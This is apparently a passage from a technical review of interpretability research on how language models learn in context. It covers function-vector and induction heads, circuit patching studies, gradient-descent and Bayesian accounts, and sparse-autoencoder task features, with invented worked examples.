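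Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure FV scores, so some of those losses may have come from ablating FV heads, as Yin and Steinhardt suspect. If the overlap in Llama-3-8B is similar to that in the 12 models, only one or two of the ten heads would also be FV heads. Those heads could account for the losses if they were important, but the small overlap is a reason to doubt that they explain all of them. An ablation with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would test this directly.

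Exclusion sets aside the heads that both perform induction and produce function vectors, so it can't show which function accounts for any effect they have on few-shot learning. A small effect from removing the other heads is also ambiguous, because the remaining heads may compensate for them.

Removing induction heads leaves the first half of the induction circuit, the previous-token heads, in place. In the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained, ablating just two previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero, while Hapax was less affected. FV heads may therefore depend on information from previous-token heads even if they don't need induction heads.

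*Task recognition* means identifying a familiar task from the examples, and *task learning* means picking up a new mapping from them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* reports that different attention heads specialise in each, with complementary roles. Producing antonyms mainly requires recognition, while using the labels "Foo" and "Bar" for fruits and animals requires learning, because the model's training doesn't establish which label goes with which category. If induction heads contribute more to learning and FV heads more to recognition, both sets of ablation results could hold for the tasks they used, but neither study tested that division.

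## How separate examples become one task representation

Function-vector (FV) heads act at the final arrow, but the information they pass on comes from the examples. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the word "cold" alone doesn't identify the task. The model has to relate "cold" to "hot" and "small" to "big", then combine the two results at the final arrow.

### Answers as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this route in *Label Words are Anchors*. They studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four classification tasks, such as labelling reviews "Positive" or "Negative". They proposed that the answers in the examples act as anchors, each collecting information from the text before it in early layers and passing it to the final position in later layers.

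To test the first half, they stopped the answers from attending to any earlier text. This changed the models' predictions considerably when done in the first five layers. Doing it in the last five layers, or isolating random other words instead, made almost no difference. Their evidence for the second half was only a correlation. In later layers, the label that received more attention from the final position was usually the one the model chose.

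They also deleted the examples and kept only the stored states of the answers and of formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. Supplying the same words as plain text gave 40.8%, so the stored states must have contained information from the rest of the examples. The states of other words held such information too. When 20 random sets of them were tried in place of the answers, the best set reached 52.3%.

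### Enriching the examples, then gathering them

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, mapped the routes in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. They treated each input, answer and separator (a tab, in place of the arrow) as one position, and looked for the smallest set of links between positions that keeps the model working. The method was as follows:

1. Write a corrupted prompt in which random words replace every input and answer, but the separators stay the same.
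2. To cut the link from position A to position B, replace the keys and values that B reads from A with those from the corrupted prompt, in every layer and head. All other positions still read the original A.
3. Cut every link outside the proposed circuit and let the model answer.

The simplest circuit, which they call parallel, links each input to its own answer, and links all the answers and the query word to the final separator. No example can influence another. Bakalova and colleagues then added links between examples where the parallel circuit fell short. With ten examples, the accuracies were:

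| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit | Links added between examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% | none |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | neighbouring inputs, neighbouring answers |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | neighbouring inputs, neighbouring answers |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | neighbouring inputs, neighbouring answers |
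| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% | every answer to all later answers |

Processing examples separately is therefore nearly enough for some tasks, but not for capitalisation or capitals. Larger models still need the links between examples. On capitalisation, the parallel circuit reached only 16% in Gemma-2 9B and 34% in the 27B version, although both full models were perfect. Adding links between the answers raised these figures to 97% and 90%.

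A search for the individual heads found the links between examples (contextualisation) mostly in the lower half of the model and the links to the final separator (aggregation) mostly in the middle and upper layers. Most of the top ten FV heads for each task belonged to the aggregation group, so the circuit describes how information reaches them.

Bakalova and colleagues then patched individual links to see what information they carry. Accuracy didn't suffer when the links from the answers to the final separator carried information from other valid examples of the same task. When they carried information from pairs with the right kinds of words but the wrong relation, such as "France → London", performance collapsed in four tasks. The exception was naming a person's sport, where the circuit kept more than 90% of its accuracy. Knowing that the inputs are people and the answers are sports is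 evidently enough for that task, which may explain why wrong answers in the examples sometimes do little harm.

The links between examples mainly carry the type of word, for instance that the inputs are countries. Cutting them led the model to copy words more often instead of doing the task.

### Whether the query selects the examples

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar route for classifying sentences. The model first encodes each sentence at the colon before its answer, then merges this encoding into the answer. At the last colon, the model performs induction by matching on meaning, finding answers whose sentences resemble the query and copying them.

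Cho and colleagues tested the circuit by blocking attention in Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.6% with four examples and 17.9 percentage points lower without any. Blocking attention from the last colon to the examples' answers lowered accuracy by only 10.2 points, so some information from the examples must arrive another way. They suggest several bypasses, including direct links from earlier colons to later ones.

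Bakalova and colleagues found no sign that the model selects examples by their similarity to the new input in their tasks. They replaced the attention keys of the example answers, or the query vector at the final separator, with those from other valid prompts for the same task. If attention from the final separator depended on this similarity, the replacements should have disrupted it and lowered accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five tasks.

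The disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. With familiar pairs such as countries and capitals, every example points to the same relation, so the model need not favor any one of them. With arbitrary labels, it must find an example of the right category. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied such labels in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Some prompts used "foo" for sentences about pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones.

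Their patches separated the two kinds of information stored at each label. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values at the labels in nine late layers carried 86% of the effect in Qwen3-4B. When they replaced one example's sentence with one from the opposite category, the keys carried most of the effect. Replacing it with another sentence from the same category had almost no effect. So later heads match on the category and copy the label, much as Cho and colleagues proposed. Running the key and query swaps on both kinds of task in a single model would test this explanation directly.

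### Adding up the examples

None of these experiments shows how the final position combines the information it gathers from several examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this for function vectors in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They tested six Gemma-2 and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on ten tasks, using 3, 5 or 10 examples.

Wang and colleagues computed a separate FV for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. To find the contribution of example i, they masked attention so that the final position could read only that example and the query word. The FV from this run is the per-example vector v_i. They then fitted

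v ≈ Σ w_i v_i

where v is the FV of the full prompt and w_i is a weight for the i-th example. The weights may differ between first and second place, for instance, but they must be the same for a whole batch of prompts.

In Gemma-2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual function vectors (FVs) was at least 0.925. The mean R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875. Injecting the fitted vectors into prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the actual FVs gave.

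Some of this additivity follows from how attention works. For a single head, let a_i be the attention to example i and o_i the output it contributes, and let a_q and o_q be the same for the query word. If masking changed nothing else, then

v_i = (a_i o_i + a_q o_q) / (a_i + a_q)

Multiplying each v_i by a_i + a_q and adding the results gives the head's full output, except that the sum includes the query's part once for every example. This holds for one head and one prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that a single set of weights will work for all 20 FV heads and a batch of prompts, or that masking will leave the later heads' inputs unchanged.

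To test how much of the fit depends on the particular examples, Wang and colleagues paired the FVs with per-example vectors from other prompts. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and R² was often 0.70 to 0.80. Randomly rotating the per-example vectors brought both measures close to zero. Much of the fit therefore comes from a direction that all the prompts for a task share, and using the correct examples adds a smaller but consistent improvement.

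The fit is worse for long prompts. With 20 country-capital examples, R² was 0.84 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.69 in the 9B version, but injecting the fitted vectors still worked about as well as injecting the actual ones.

### Examples that fit two tasks

Adding up the examples can go wrong if some of them fit more than one task. In the prompt "put → put, sing → sang, cut → cut, run →", the first and third pairs fit both "copy the word" and "give the past tense", and only "sing → sang" rules out copying.

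Suppose each per-example vector has two numbers, the first for evidence that the task is copying and the second for evidence that it is forming the past tense. "Put → put" and "cut → cut" both have the vector (3, 1), and "sing → sang" has (0, 3). These values and the weights below are invented.

| Weights on "put", "sing" and "cut" | Copying | Past tense | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (later examples count more) | 2.1 | 1.6 | "run" |
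| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 (the clear example counts more) | 1.2 | 2.2 | "ran" |

The vectors are the same in both rows, so a change in attention is enough to correct the answer.

Wang and colleagues found this kind of shift in prompts with roughly two ambiguous examples for every clear one. They compared the intact model with one in which the examples couldn't attend to each other. Their past-tense prompts had ten examples, three of them clear. When the examples couldn't attend to each other, the clear ones received 32% of the attention that FV heads gave to examples, about what one would expect by chance. In the intact model, they received 61%.

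The fitted weights changed in the same way. In five-example prompts for the same task, the second and fourth examples were the clear ones:

| | 1st | 2nd (clear) | 3rd | 4th (clear) | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated examples | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The isolated weights mostly increase toward the end of the prompt, but they are already slightly higher for clear examples. This difference comes from the keys. When Wang and colleagues gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, or the reverse, attention again depended mainly on position. Communication between the examples then increases the difference.

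Bakalova and colleagues had already shown that communication between examples matters. When seven of the ten examples used ambiguous verbs, Gemma-2 2B gave the correct past tense 95% of the time. The parallel circuit managed only 56%, and most of its errors were copies of the verb. A larger circuit with many links between examples reached 90%. Accuracy fell to 46% when the researchers replaced what the final separator read from the three unambiguous examples with activations from a prompt whose examples were all correct and unambiguous. The same replacement at the ambiguous examples did not reduce accuracy.

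So the clear examples can outweigh the ambiguous ones only after the model has processed them together. Because the patch replaced keys and values at the same time, the result doesn't show whether this contextualisation changes how much attention the clear examples receive or what information they pass on.

### Attention or content

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of where attention goes, which the queries and keys determine, from the effect of what it copies, the values. They took the queries and keys from either the intact model or the one with isolated examples, and independently took the values from either model. For each of the four combinations, they injected the resulting function vector into prompts without examples and measured accuracy.

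Take these invented accuracies:

| | Isolated values | Intact values |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated queries and keys | 40% | 45% |
| Intact queries and keys | 70% | 80% |

Changing the queries and keys adds 30 percentage points in the first column and 35 in the second, or 32.5 on average. Changing the values adds 5 points in the first row and 10 in the second, or 7.5 on average. The two averages add to the total gain of 40 points. This way of dividing a gain, known as the Shapley value, does not depend on which change is made first.

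Wang and colleagues counted a contribution if it reached 5 percentage points. They had 180 combinations of model, task, number of examples and arrangement for ambiguous prompts, and 90 combinations for ordinary ones:

| What improved the FV | Ambiguous prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 93 | 25 |
| Copied content only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |

For ambiguous prompts, contextualisation helps mostly by redirecting attention. Changes to the copied content sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. For ordinary prompts, neither effect made much difference in more than half the combinations. This fits the finding that swapping keys or queries left accuracy unchanged in the ordinary tasks Bakalova and colleagues studied.

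The redirection also doesn't depend much on which word the model has to transform. When Wang and colleagues replaced the final position's query vector with one from a prompt with unrelated examples, attention in most ambiguous tasks moved back toward the ambiguous examples. Changing only the query word mainly reduced the total attention to the examples. The exception was capitalisation, where the query word had the larger influence on which examples the heads attended to more.

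### More examples, and their order

If the FV is roughly a weighted average, extra examples help by averaging out differences between pairs. Suppose each per-example vector is a shared task direction plus an independent deviation of the same typical size. With equal weights, averaging four examples halves the deviation, and averaging sixteen reduces it to a quarter, so the first few examples help most. Wang and colleagues suggest that redundancy between examples may explain why accuracy levels off in long prompts, but they did not test this directly.

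A result from Gao and Gao supports averaging. In their models, each head that retrieves labels divided a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples, however many there were. Their task used arbitrary labels, and FV heads may behave differently.

The order of the examples matters in at least two ways. First, later examples often count for more, as in the invented prompt. If "sing → sang" came last, with the same weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, copying would score 1.5 and the past tense 2.0, so the answer would be "ran" without any shift of attention toward clear examples. Second, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An ambiguous pair at the start can affect how the model represents a clear pair after it, but not the reverse, so reordering the examples can change the per-example vectors as well as their weights.

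Models also partly correct for where examples appear in the prompt. In country-capital prompts with ten examples, contextualisation moved the average position of the FV heads' attention from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that perfectly even attention would give. In Gao and Gao's circuit, about two dozen heads work against the most recent label, and removing them left the model biased toward that label.

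Additivity doesn't show where each v_i comes from. The mask limits what the final position can read, but in the intact model the examples have already exchanged information by then. A per-example vector for "big → small" may therefore also contain information from "hot → cold". The vectors still add up when the examples are isolated to remove this influence, but this doesn't explain how the model turns "big" and "small" into a direction that means "opposite". Bakalova and colleagues didn't interpret the MLPs or the individual heads in their circuit, and they suggest combining the circuit with sparse features, some of which are active on the answers.

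## Accounts in which the model runs a learning algorithm on the prompt

Some researchers start from a model's answers, rather than its circuits, and look for a learning algorithm that would give the same answers from the same examples. Their accounts fall into two families. In one, the forward pass (a single run of the model on the prompt) has the same effect as gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks. In the other, it has the same effect as Bayesian inference, with each example shifting the odds between tasks the model learned in training.

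### One gradient step as attention

Linear regression is the usual test case because researchers can calculate the right answer. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. A linear model predicts y = wx, and its squared-error loss is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

The gradient is Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 it equals −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2), or −10, so a step of size 0.2 moves w from 0 to 2. The prediction for the query is then 2 × 3 = 6.

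Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, gives the same answer without changing any weights. Let each example's key be its input and its value be its output, let the query vector be the new input, and let the output weights multiply the total by 0.2. The result is

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The two calculations always agree, because they are the same sum in a different order:

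(η Σ y_i x_i) · x = η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where η is the step size and x is the query. The left side adds up the examples to get new weights and then applies them to the query. The right side compares the query with each example and then adds up the results.

The match depends on leaving out the softmax. Softmax would turn the scores of 3 and 6 into attention weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the head would return 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can't reach 6, and no fixed rescaling of the output would be right for every query.

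### Small models trained on regression

A construction like this shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained a single linear attention layer on prompts that each contained ten examples of a new random linear function. The layer did as well as one gradient step with the best possible step size. Averaging its weights with the hand-built ones, after a correction for scale, did not change the loss, which is evidence about the weights as well as the predictions. The trained and hand-built layers also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training.

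Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser when the models used softmax attention and normalisation, as standard transformers do.

These models received each input and its output in a single token, which ordinary prompts don't provide. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to merge each pair in its first layer, and its performance matched one gradient step rather than two. The previous-token head in the induction circuit does a similar job, and the researchers suggest that induction could be a special case of gradient-based learning.

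Larger models seem to use a better algorithm. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of various sizes on problems with eight-dimensional inputs. They compared the models' predictions with those of one gradient step, ordinary least squares (which finds the weights with the smallest squared error), and ridge regression (which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² for large weights). One-layer models were closest to a gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers matched least squares.

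For a single input dimension, the ridge solution is

w = Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + λ)

For the examples above, this is 10 / (5 + λ). The prediction for the query is again 6 with λ = 0, which is ordinary least squares, and 5 with λ = 1.

When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the λ that best described the model was the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights across tasks. This is the Bayes-optimal value when the weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The two families of accounts therefore overlap, and in this setting the model's answers alone cannot distinguish them.

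The researchers also used probes, small networks trained to predict a quantity from another model's activations. In a problem with four-dimensional inputs, the probes could recover Σ x_i y_i around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This order is expected because the weights depend on the sum. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

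### Pretrained language models are different

Both of these studies used small transformers trained only on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the results show that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, but don't support the stronger conclusion, often drawn from them, that a model trained on ordinary text has such weights.

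One argument against the construction by von Oswald and colleagues as an account of real models is that its weights are too sparse. At the size of LLaMA 7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in its query and key matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rotation of the residual stream can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that does the same thing. A better argument is that the construction divides by the number of examples, so a fixed set of weights works only for prompts with one particular number of examples.

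Their argument about order is harder to answer. A gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's output depends on the order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with training methods that depend somewhat on order. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not a version in which later examples count for more.

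They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. On news classification, the model's ten most likely next tokens overlapped more between two orderings of the same prompt than between prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also worked poorly with so few examples, reaching 42% accuracy with eight and 69% with 512.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or the value weights of one layer, and say they could not search every possible subset of weights. Fine-tuning the language model's own weights may also fail to imitate the process that Akyürek and colleagues propose, in which the prompt trains a small linear model that exists only in the activations. The experiments are good evidence that learning from a prompt isn't equivalent to fine-tuning, but they don't rule out every learning algorithm inside the forward pass.

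### Examples as implicit weight updates

A more recent result applies to real attention, softmax included. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output at the query without the examples, and a′ the output with them. The examples then have the same effect on the MLP as changing W by

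ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The formula requires a to be nonzero. The update has rank one and is the smallest change to W, in Frobenius norm, that has this effect.

Suppose all three quantities are single numbers, with W = 3, a = 2 and a′ = 4. With the examples, the MLP receives 4 and computes 3 × 4 = 12. Without them, it receives 2 and would need a weight of 6 to produce 12. So the examples have the same effect as raising the weight from 3 to 6. But for another query, with a = 1 and a′ = 4, the weight would have to be 12. This update therefore depends on the query, unlike ordinary training, which produces one set of weights for all queries.

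Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes the update. The theorem also applies to recurrent networks, and it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. It therefore can't by itself explain why only trained models learn from examples.

They also rewrite the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form follows from algebra alone, because one can write any sequence of additive changes as gradient steps on a loss chosen to fit. The steps reduce the squared error on the examples only if attention is linear and the weights are specially chosen.

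In their experiments on transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit updates reduced the error much as fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions. A single fixed update, fitted to many queries, also worked approximately on new ones. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), Innocenti and Achour extended the theory to every position in the prompt, to later layers and to layer normalisation, and again tested it on linear regression. It is still not known whether the updates resemble useful learning in a large language model.

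### Updating a belief about the task

In Bayesian accounts, training teaches the model to infer what kind of document it is reading, because this helps it predict the next words. A biography, for example, is likely to mention nationality and then occupation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model uses the same skill on examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it infers what the examples have in common and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

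Let θ stand for a possible task or, in their terms, a concept. The prediction is then an average over tasks, with each task weighted by its probability given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ p(answer | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt)

Each example changes these probabilities. Suppose the model initially gives the task "opposites" a probability of 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that each example, such as "hot → cold", is ten times as likely under "opposites" as under the alternatives. Each one multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio of 10, which adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to their logarithm:

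| Examples | Odds | Probability of "opposites" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 100 to 9 | 0.92 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9 | 0.99 | 4.71 |

The probability levels off, but the log-odds keep rising by equal steps. Examples that fit two tasks equally well, such as "put → put" for copying and the past tense, have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't help to choose between the tasks. A Bayesian learner should rely on the unambiguous pairs. Gemma-2 and Llama models partly do this by shifting attention toward those pairs.

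Prompts differ from ordinary text because they join unrelated examples. A biography, for instance, would rarely go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still identify the task, given enough examples, if each one provides more information about the task than the unusual transitions between examples obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, that this text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and that the prompt's task is among those in the mixture.

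On a small synthetic dataset built this way, both transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) learned from examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Since LSTMs do this without attention heads, the account can't show which parts of a transformer do the inference. Larger models also learned better from the prompt even when their training loss was the same, a result the theory doesn't cover.

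There is evidence that large language models aren't exact Bayesian learners. Suppose the order of examples carries no information and an exact Bayesian learner gives an answer a probability of 0.53. The probabilities it might hold after one more example must then average 0.53, weighted by how likely it considers each example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year in which language models violated this rule, known as the martingale property. Language models are also sensitive to the order of examples, which is a related problem, although a model that treats the prompt as continuous text, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues, has some reason to be.

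### Random labels

The two families make different predictions about the effect of wrong answers in the examples. A regression algorithm fits whatever outputs it receives. If the examples above become (1, 4) and (2, 2), one gradient step of the same size predicts 4.8 instead of 6, and with random outputs the algorithm would learn nothing useful. A Bayesian learner that already knows the task might need the examples only to recognise it.

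*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, this barely reduced accuracy in 12 models, including GPT-3. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the format mattered more than whether the labels were correct.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is the product of two factors, one for the input and format and one for the answer given the input. If these are 5 and 2, the ratio is 10. If a wrong label changes the second factor to ½, the ratio is 2.5, which still favours the right task. Four such examples would raise the probability of the right task from 0.10 to 0.81.

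A model can do well with shuffled answers only when the rest of each example shows what the task is. In experiments by Todd and colleagues, GPT-J did much worse with shuffled answers. Many of their tasks, such as finding antonyms, have open-ended answers and inputs that could belong to other tasks, so the model must rely more on how inputs and answers are paired to identify the task.

### Recognising a task and learning one

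Pan and colleagues (2023) measured task recognition and task learning separately. To measure recognition, they gave the examples random labels, so the model could rely only on recognizing a familiar task. To measure learning, they replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, such as a number or a letter instead of "positive".

Recognition alone gave results well above chance in the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, but it didn't improve with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both. A result from random labels is therefore weak evidence about what a large model can learn from many correct examples.

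Ridge regression is both a learning algorithm and a Bayesian estimate, so the Bayesian account covers learning as well as recognition. The difference between recognition and learning depends on which tasks have some probability before the prompt begins. A learner that gives probability to only a few tasks has to choose among them, while one that gives probability to every possible slope can learn a slope it has not seen before.

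Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with different numbers of tasks. With few tasks, the models behaved like a Bayesian estimator whose prior covered only the training tasks, and failed on new ones. Above a threshold number of tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and could solve new tasks.

If training included only the slopes 1 and 2.5, with very little noise, a learner that had memorised them would settle on 2.5 after seeing (1, 2) and (2, 4), because 2.5 is closer to the examples' slope of 2. It would then predict 7.5 for the query 3. A learner that considers every slope, as ridge regression does, would predict 6. Raventós and colleagues call this second kind of learning "non-Bayesian" in their paper's title, but it is non-Bayesian only relative to the training tasks, since ridge regression is Bayesian for a broader set of tasks.

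Both strategies can be present in one model. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's predictions as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the prediction here would be 7.05. In this framework, the weights change during training according to how well each strategy fits the data and how complex it is. The framework predicts the model's outputs closely without access to its parameters, so it doesn't show whether separate circuits carry out the two strategies.

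A model can know the relevant facts and still fail to recognize the task. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on synthetic sequences that each listed several attributes of one subject, as an encyclopedia entry might give a landmark's country, age and style. The models learned the facts, but their accuracy was near zero on prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", which require them to infer that the attribute is the country.

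Fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects corrected the initial failure for the other half too. It also produced compact encodings of the attribute type, which became more distinct as the prompt included more examples. The initial failure is compatible with the theory of Xie and colleagues. In the training sequences, the subject stayed the same while the attribute type kept changing, so inferring an attribute type shared by several subjects would not have helped the model predict them.

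### How these accounts fit with circuits

Akyürek and colleagues distinguish the kind of algorithm that describes a model's answers from the way the model computes them. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. For example, the transformers that learned Markov chains came close to the best Bayesian prediction by using an induction circuit that counted earlier matches.

Different computations can also give the same answers. For the query 3, one gradient step and exact least squares both give 6, but only least squares needs Σ x_i², which is 5 here. The probes in 2022 could only suggest which computation a model uses, but changing the values it stores would test this. If researchers could find where a model stores Σ x_i² and change it to 10, a least-squares model should predict 3, while a model that takes one gradient step should still predict 6. Changing the stored value of Σ x_i y_i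 from 10 to 5 should lower both predictions to 3.

For word tasks, the corresponding quantity is the log-odds of the task. A researcher could measure how strongly the residual stream at the final arrow points in the "opposites" direction as examples accumulate. In a model trained on synthetic tasks, the researcher can calculate the true log-odds from how the data were generated. If the model updates in a Bayesian way, the measured signal should grow by equal steps for equally informative examples, barely change after an ambiguous one, and start lower for tasks that were rare in training.

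Softmax attention makes such growth difficult, because a head's output is a weighted average, which doesn't keep growing as examples are added. More examples can draw the head's attention away from other tokens, but their share can't exceed 100%. If the other tokens together attract as much attention as four examples, then one, two, four and eight examples receive 20%, 33%, 50% and 67% of the head's attention. The function vectors that roughly add up over examples could therefore level off well before the log-odds do. If the model's final answers still followed the log-odds, later layers would have to amplify the signal.

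*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins to connect the two kinds of description. It starts with regression problems in which tasks vary along only a few directions, so a learner has to estimate only a few numbers. If language models do something similar, a small part of the residual stream should carry most of the information about the task.

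In Llama-3-8B, patching 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy on prompts about factual relations. Patching all the other dimensions restored none. Patching the same subspace from a prompt about a different relation shifted the answers toward that relation. These results show where the task information is, but not that it behaves like a Bayesian belief. A test could add a fixed amount along the direction that separates two tasks, in prompts with one, two or four examples. If the direction encodes log-odds, the log-odds of the answers that distinguish the tasks should shift by about the same amount for each number of examples, as long as neither task is already close to certain.

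## Task-detection and task-execution features

Tang and colleagues used patching to narrow the task information in Llama-3-8B down to a few dozen dimensions of the residual stream, but those dimensions have no labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to describe the same kind of information using features that people can interpret. They worked mainly with Gemma-1 2B, a Google model with 18 layers. For every layer, they trained an SAE on the residual stream, another on the attention output, and a transcoder for the MLP. Their 23 tasks included antonyms, plurals, verb forms, translation, facts about people and places, and picking one element from a list.

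Researchers found two main kinds of feature. Task-detection features are active on the answers in the examples, where the text has just completed an instance of the task. Task-execution features are active on the arrow between an input and its answer, and adding their directions to the residual stream makes the model perform the task.

### Why an autoencoder struggles with task vectors

Feeding task vectors to an SAE worked poorly as a way to find task features in Gemma-1 2B, even though a task vector can stand in for the examples. Task vectors worked best in the model's middle layers, and the researchers chose layer 12. The SAE returned more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the vector rebuilt from these features had noticeably less effect than the original.

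The problem was worse in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, which the team had studied first. A 2024 post about that work, *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, reports roughly 100 active features per vector. For English-to-Spanish translation, the rebuilt vector lost almost all its effect.

One reason is that an SAE learns from activations at single tokens, while a task vector is an average of activations at many arrow tokens. Suppose a temperature feature has strength 8 at one arrow in sixteen, where the pair is "hot → cold", and is inactive at the others (invented figures). The average contains this feature at strength 0.5, along with similarly weak features from the other pairs. Single activations rarely contain such a mixture, so training on them doesn't ensure that the SAE will decompose the average well.

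This can't be the whole explanation, because Kharlapenko and colleagues got an equally good starting point for their later analysis when they encoded each activation separately and then averaged the feature strengths. Much of the residual stream at an arrow is unrelated to the particular task. In Phi-3, the task-related features were mostly hidden among features that are active on a large share of all tokens and features for repeated patterns, which any list of examples would activate.

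Inference-time optimisation (ITO) didn't solve the problem either. It searches the SAE's dictionary, without using the encoder, for a small set of features that best fits the vector. In some Phi-3 examples, roughly the first 30 features it would select were active on a large share of all tokens. Because ITO selects features by how well they reproduce the vector, it finds those that make up most of it, even if they do little to produce "slow".

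### Task vector cleaning

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore looked for features that reproduce the vector's effect instead of the vector itself. For antonyms, their method, task vector cleaning, works like this:

1. Average the residual stream at the arrows over 16 prompts with 16 examples each. This is the task vector.
2. Encode it with the SAE, and use the feature strengths as the starting weights θ.
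3. Decode θ into a vector v_θ, and add v_θ at the arrow in prompts without examples, such as "fast →".
4. Adjust θ by gradient descent, leaving the model and the SAE unchanged, to minimise

   L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

5. Stop when the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 steps.

Here L_NLL is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If λ is 0.01, a feature with weight 5 adds 0.05 to the penalty. Removing that feature lowers the total if the answer loss rises by only 0.02, but the feature stays if its removal would raise the answer loss by 0.4. The objective has no term for how closely v_θ resembles the original task vector.

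In Gemma-1 2B, cleaning removed about 70% of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect. Across several models, including Phi-3, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, it removed 50 to 80%. The effect stayed relatively intact for λ between 0.001 and 0.025. ITO did worse in almost every comparison. For most tasks in Gemma-1 2B, 5 to 15 features remained at layer 12, few enough for a person to inspect one by one.

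### Features that act just before the answer

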